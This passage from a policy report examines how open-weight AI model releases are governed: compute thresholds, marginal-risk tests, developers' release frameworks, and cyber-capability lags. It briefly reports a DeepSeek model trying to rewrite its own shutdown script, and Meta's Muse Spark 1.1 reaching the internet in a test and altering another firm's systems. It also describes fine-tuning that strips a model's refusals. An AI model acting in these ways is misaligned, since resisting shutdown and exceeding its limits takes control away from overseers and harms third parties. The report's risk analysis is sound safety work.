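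On this evidence, chip controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them from publishing models near the frontier. If the forecasts are right, tighter enforcement would add perhaps three to six months to the gap. That could be valuable if defenders used the time, and the effect should grow if the best models come to need training runs of 10^27 FLOP or more. But the controls also encourage China to build a chip industry that the United States can't restrict. Ansari warns that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies dominate chip manufacturing, and that this period is getting shorter.

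### A model below the threshold with thousands of later users

Suppose a developer publishes the 70-billion-parameter model, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below both the European and the American thresholds. Then 500 companies each fine-tune it on 20 billion new tokens, using 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP each. The original training and all the fine-tuning together use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

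If the companies work separately, they produce 500 models trained with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and none crosses the threshold. If each company starts from the previous one's model, the last version crosses it, but the company that made that version contributed less than a thousandth of the total. That is far below the one-third share at which the EU normally treats someone who modifies a model as its provider.

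Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take more such jobs, about 11,000. Even then, the law might not cover anyone, because it counts changes that "the developer applies" and describes a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. If a long chain of strangers ran the jobs, a court might find that none of them fits this description.

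Users can improve a model with much less computation than this. Davidson and colleagues found that a typical improvement was worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and by Ord's rule, ten times as much inference is worth another factor of five. If the two gains multiplied, the example model would perform like one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold in the table of laws, while its official total would hardly change. The gains may overlap, because two improvements can fix the same weakness, but a single fivefold gain is enough to take the model past the level the EU's threshold represents.

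A regulator could allow for both gains by setting the threshold 25 times lower, at 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The lower threshold would cover training runs that cost about $560,000, and so many more developers. Alternatively, the regulator could keep a high threshold and use other evidence to identify dangerous models below it, as the Commission's power of designation allows. That works best if someone tests the model before release with the tools and inference that its users are likely to add.

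Controls on training do not affect weights that are already public. If every government stopped large training runs tomorrow, people who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep finding ways to get better results from it.

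## Deciding whether and how to release weights

Between the end of training and the first public download, only the developer has a copy of the finished model. The developer can now test what the model can do, whereas before training a regulator could only guess from the planned FLOP. The developer can also still decide who gets the model.

A developer can use the model only internally, offer it to vetted partners, sell hosted access, let approved organisations download the weights, or publish them for anyone to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) identifies public download as the critical boundary, the point at which the developer loses control of the model.

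Letting only approved recipients download the weights is closer to publishing them than it may seem, because every recipient can copy the file. If 100 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

### What a release adds to existing risks

Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do:

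marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose a novice succeeds at some dangerous task in 4% of attempts with a search engine, 11% with the best published model and 12% with a new model. The new model adds eight percentage points compared with the search engine but only one compared with the best published model. The novice might succeed in 15% of attempts with a hosted model, but only after getting past its safeguards. A developer that uses hosted models as its baseline therefore has to estimate how well their safeguards work.

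Zhang notes that agreeing on a baseline is often hard. In a framework from Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. They recommend the most intensive tests and an outside audit for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, and lighter checks for one well below them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

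Testing only the release version of a model can understate the marginal risk, because misusers can modify it. In a worst-case test, the developer's experts fine-tune the model for the misuse they fear and then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it trained on hacking exercises. They had OpenAI's best training methods, which few people trying to misuse the model could match.

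"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

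On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It scored lower than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

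Wallace and colleagues accepted that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models. Their comparison probably overstated the increase, because they fine-tuned their own model for misuse but not its open competitors. But it covered only the methods available in 2025. If someone later finds a better way to improve gpt-oss, OpenAI can't undo the release.

Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A company that hosts a model can respond to problems later, but a developer that publishes weights must decide beforehand how much uncertainty to accept.

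Cost is a smaller problem for the developers of the largest models. Spending $1 million on computation for a worst-case test would add about 0.7% to the estimated $140 million cost of renting hardware for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. For the 70-billion-parameter example model, which cost about $9 million to train, it would add 11%.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns a separate level for each area, so a model with average overall scores can still face the strictest conditions in one area.

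| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the risk is to the company's red lines; reduce the risk; consider a staged release; get approval from the ethics committee |
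| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Also document a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

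DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately. If it plans to publish a model, it must test that model without the filters that protect its hosted service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. But even tests without filters will understate what a skilled misuser could achieve unless DeepSeek also fine-tunes the model for the misuse it fears, as OpenAI did.

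The boundary between L1 and L2 moves whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. If Moonshot AI released one that was better at hacking, a DeepSeek model that had needed the committee's approval could drop to L1, because its marginal risk would have fallen even though its abilities hadn't changed. The red lines are more stable, but ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the margin. Outsiders may therefore not be able to tell whether a documented margin is large or small.

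### The staged release of GLM-5.3

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 also has three categories. Developers can publish a "green" model with ordinary documentation and monitoring. The framework calls for restricted or staged access to a "yellow" model and for suspending the release of a "red" one.

Tse and colleagues classify a model as green only if the risk is acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm. They therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could do with it. They also consider how well society could withstand the harm, so a model that is too dangerous today might become acceptable once defences improve. They give no formula for combining these factors, and two careful reviewers could put the same model in different categories.

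Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in a controlled setting. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model as a hosted service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI's statement about the release is dated 14 August 2026, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the weights were available. The public waited at most ten weeks after the statement for the weights.

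The example shows that a company can stage a release and still publish the weights within a few months. It is weaker evidence about how much safety the stages added, because Z.AI helped write the framework, and the framework doesn't report what the security partners found or whether Z.AI changed the model in response.

### What a few months' delay buys

In July 2026, AISI estimated how long defenders have after a new hacking ability appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one. It tested two of the strongest open models available and looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

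| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Defenders therefore have perhaps two or three months less time to prepare.

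A technically trained non-specialist could typically solve the 18 easiest short tasks, while the eight hardest needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The 32-step network attack covered about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

AISI didn't tune its set-up to maximise the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly, and the true lag may be shorter. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The results also don't establish whether a model that stopped at a particular step lacked the hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long task. AISI tested only cybersecurity, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

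The estimate may already be out of date, because two closed models that appeared in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. If the lag of four to seven months also holds for them, an open model should have matched them between August and November.

Kimi K3 had not caught up with the leading models by July. Moonshot hosted the model for eleven days before publishing the weights, so the UK's AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could test it before the weights were public. They published their first results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. The table uses figures from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

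| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Score for exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading models. UK AISI and CAISI did not say how many months behind it was, and they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its one complete attack shows that it can compromise a small, weakly defended network without human help once someone gives it a way in.

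A staged release gives defenders more time. Adding ten weeks to a lag of four to seven months is useful if software companies use the time to find and fix flaws and their customers install the updates. The extra time does little for machines that nobody updates, and it is short compared with the years it can take to develop vaccines and treatments against a biological attack.

Delaying a release also hurts defenders, because those who can't use the leading closed models have to wait for open ones. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion with GLM-5.2, it depended on weights that Z.AI had published only the month before.

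### Other developers and small steps

A company that withholds a dangerous model can't stop another from publishing a similar one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers have no common standard, so one can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. If five companies have comparable models, decide independently and each have an 80% chance of withholding theirs, the chance that all five do so is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

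R Street Institute similarly objects that restricting closed models may determine only who gets an ability easily and who has to look elsewhere. Lawfare reports that, the day after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from several months earlier, so it was not an equal substitute.

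Withholding a model's weights prevents more misuse the further the model is ahead of those already open. If a company withholds a model stronger than any open one, misusers have to wait until a competitor catches up, which may take months. Withholding the tenth strongest achieves little, because they can use one of the nine stronger models. DeepSeek's levels reflect this by placing few conditions on models weaker than the best open one.

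A rule based only on marginal risk can allow a series of increases that each look harmless to add up to a large one. If a novice succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time and each new release raises that rate by a tenth of its current value, eight releases raise it to 21%, even though each developer could correctly say that its own model had added little.

Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend. DeepSeek's policy requires the company to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to each risk, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). Keeping this record won't prevent the problem unless the company can block a release based on the cumulative figure. It would be more reliable to compare each model with a fixed limit, or with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest competitor.

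### Companies as their own judges

In all these schemes, the developer decides whether its own model is safe enough to publish. DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). They come from the company's own management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company can invite outside experts. DeepSeek separates the people who test models from those who manage releases. This should reduce the pressure on testers, but both groups work for DeepSeek. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

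Outside review helps, but the gpt-oss test shows how narrow it can be. OpenAI asked the non-profit model evaluator METR (2025) to comment on its methods. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review METR's report before publication.

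METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six urgent and found that OpenAI had carried out five of them, including adding training data closer to one of the biology tests. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but can't check how close either model came to the level at which OpenAI would have called it too dangerous.

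Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of early 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. DeepSeek has promised that each future model card will summarise the test results and explain why it released the model. Outsiders could then check that information, but only after the weights are public.

### The cost of withholding weights

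Withholding weights leaves the most capable models with the few companies that can train them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that US rules that penalise open-weight models would favour closed ones and hand leadership in open models to other countries. The July industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, compares open weights to open-source software, which most of the internet runs on. The comparison is a good argument for openness in general, but it helps less in deciding whether to publish a particular dangerous model. A software project can fix a flaw and offer everyone an update, but someone who wants to misuse a model's dangerous ability has no reason to install a safer version.

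Developers can keep some of the benefits of releasing weights by letting vetted researchers inspect them and customers use a hosted version. But neither gives users the privacy and independence of running their own copy.

DeepSeek's policy limits this loss in two ways. First, the strictest conditions apply only to models that match the leading closed models in some risk area, and open models have usually been several months behind. Second, DeepSeek compares its models with current competitors, so a withheld model should fall to a lower level as those competitors improve. Withholding would then usually delay release by some months, unless the risk was too close to a red line.

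### Government review before release

Zhang observes that government bodies recognise restricting weight release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. The US government has published few details about its voluntary safety review for advanced models, and MacCarthy wrote in August that the review "apparently excludes open weight models". He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

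MacCarthy gives the example of two models from Meta. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, and that plan would apparently exempt it from the review.

The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a publisher of weights, unlike a host, can't correct its mistakes after release. Opponents of a review argue that it would be pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too. A stronger reply is that reviewers can test the model after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that a government can also test a foreign model before its weights are public, if the developer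 hosts it first. But neither of the governments that assessed Kimi K3 had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing it.

MacCarthy would make the review a condition of access to the US market for both foreign and American models, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to take part. For models that failed the review, the proposal would depend on banning their use, which works against businesses and hosts but much less well against private users.

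China has more direct influence over most of the leading open-weight developers. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that included barring public release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, August 2026) describes an emerging system in which companies could freely publish basic models, but would need a security review for frontier models and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China.

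On 16 October, the Chinese government published a draft list of technologies whose export it would prohibit or restrict, including 23 AI-related additions. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. EconoTimes reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes top-ranked general models as one of the draft's main targets.

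According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the Chinese draft covers models with restricted technology that are deployed abroad, but not access through a hosted service. The US directive of June, by contrast, treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. Exempting hosted access makes sense because the host can withdraw it later. If publishing weights counts as deployment abroad, a company would need permission before putting a restricted model on a site like Hugging Face, where anyone in the world can download it.

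In its October analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS interprets the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. The shift is not certain, because the list was still a draft in October and open weights also serve Chinese interests. Cheung and Wang argue that open models help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chip makers a model to optimise for.

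The draft's stated purpose is to protect national security and keep core technology in China, which overlaps only partly with preventing misuse. Officials might restrict a commercially valuable model that is not dangerous, or allow a dangerous model that they do not consider strategically important. Foreign governments and companies that rely on Chinese weights could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but might get later versions only as a hosted service that the supplier could cut off.
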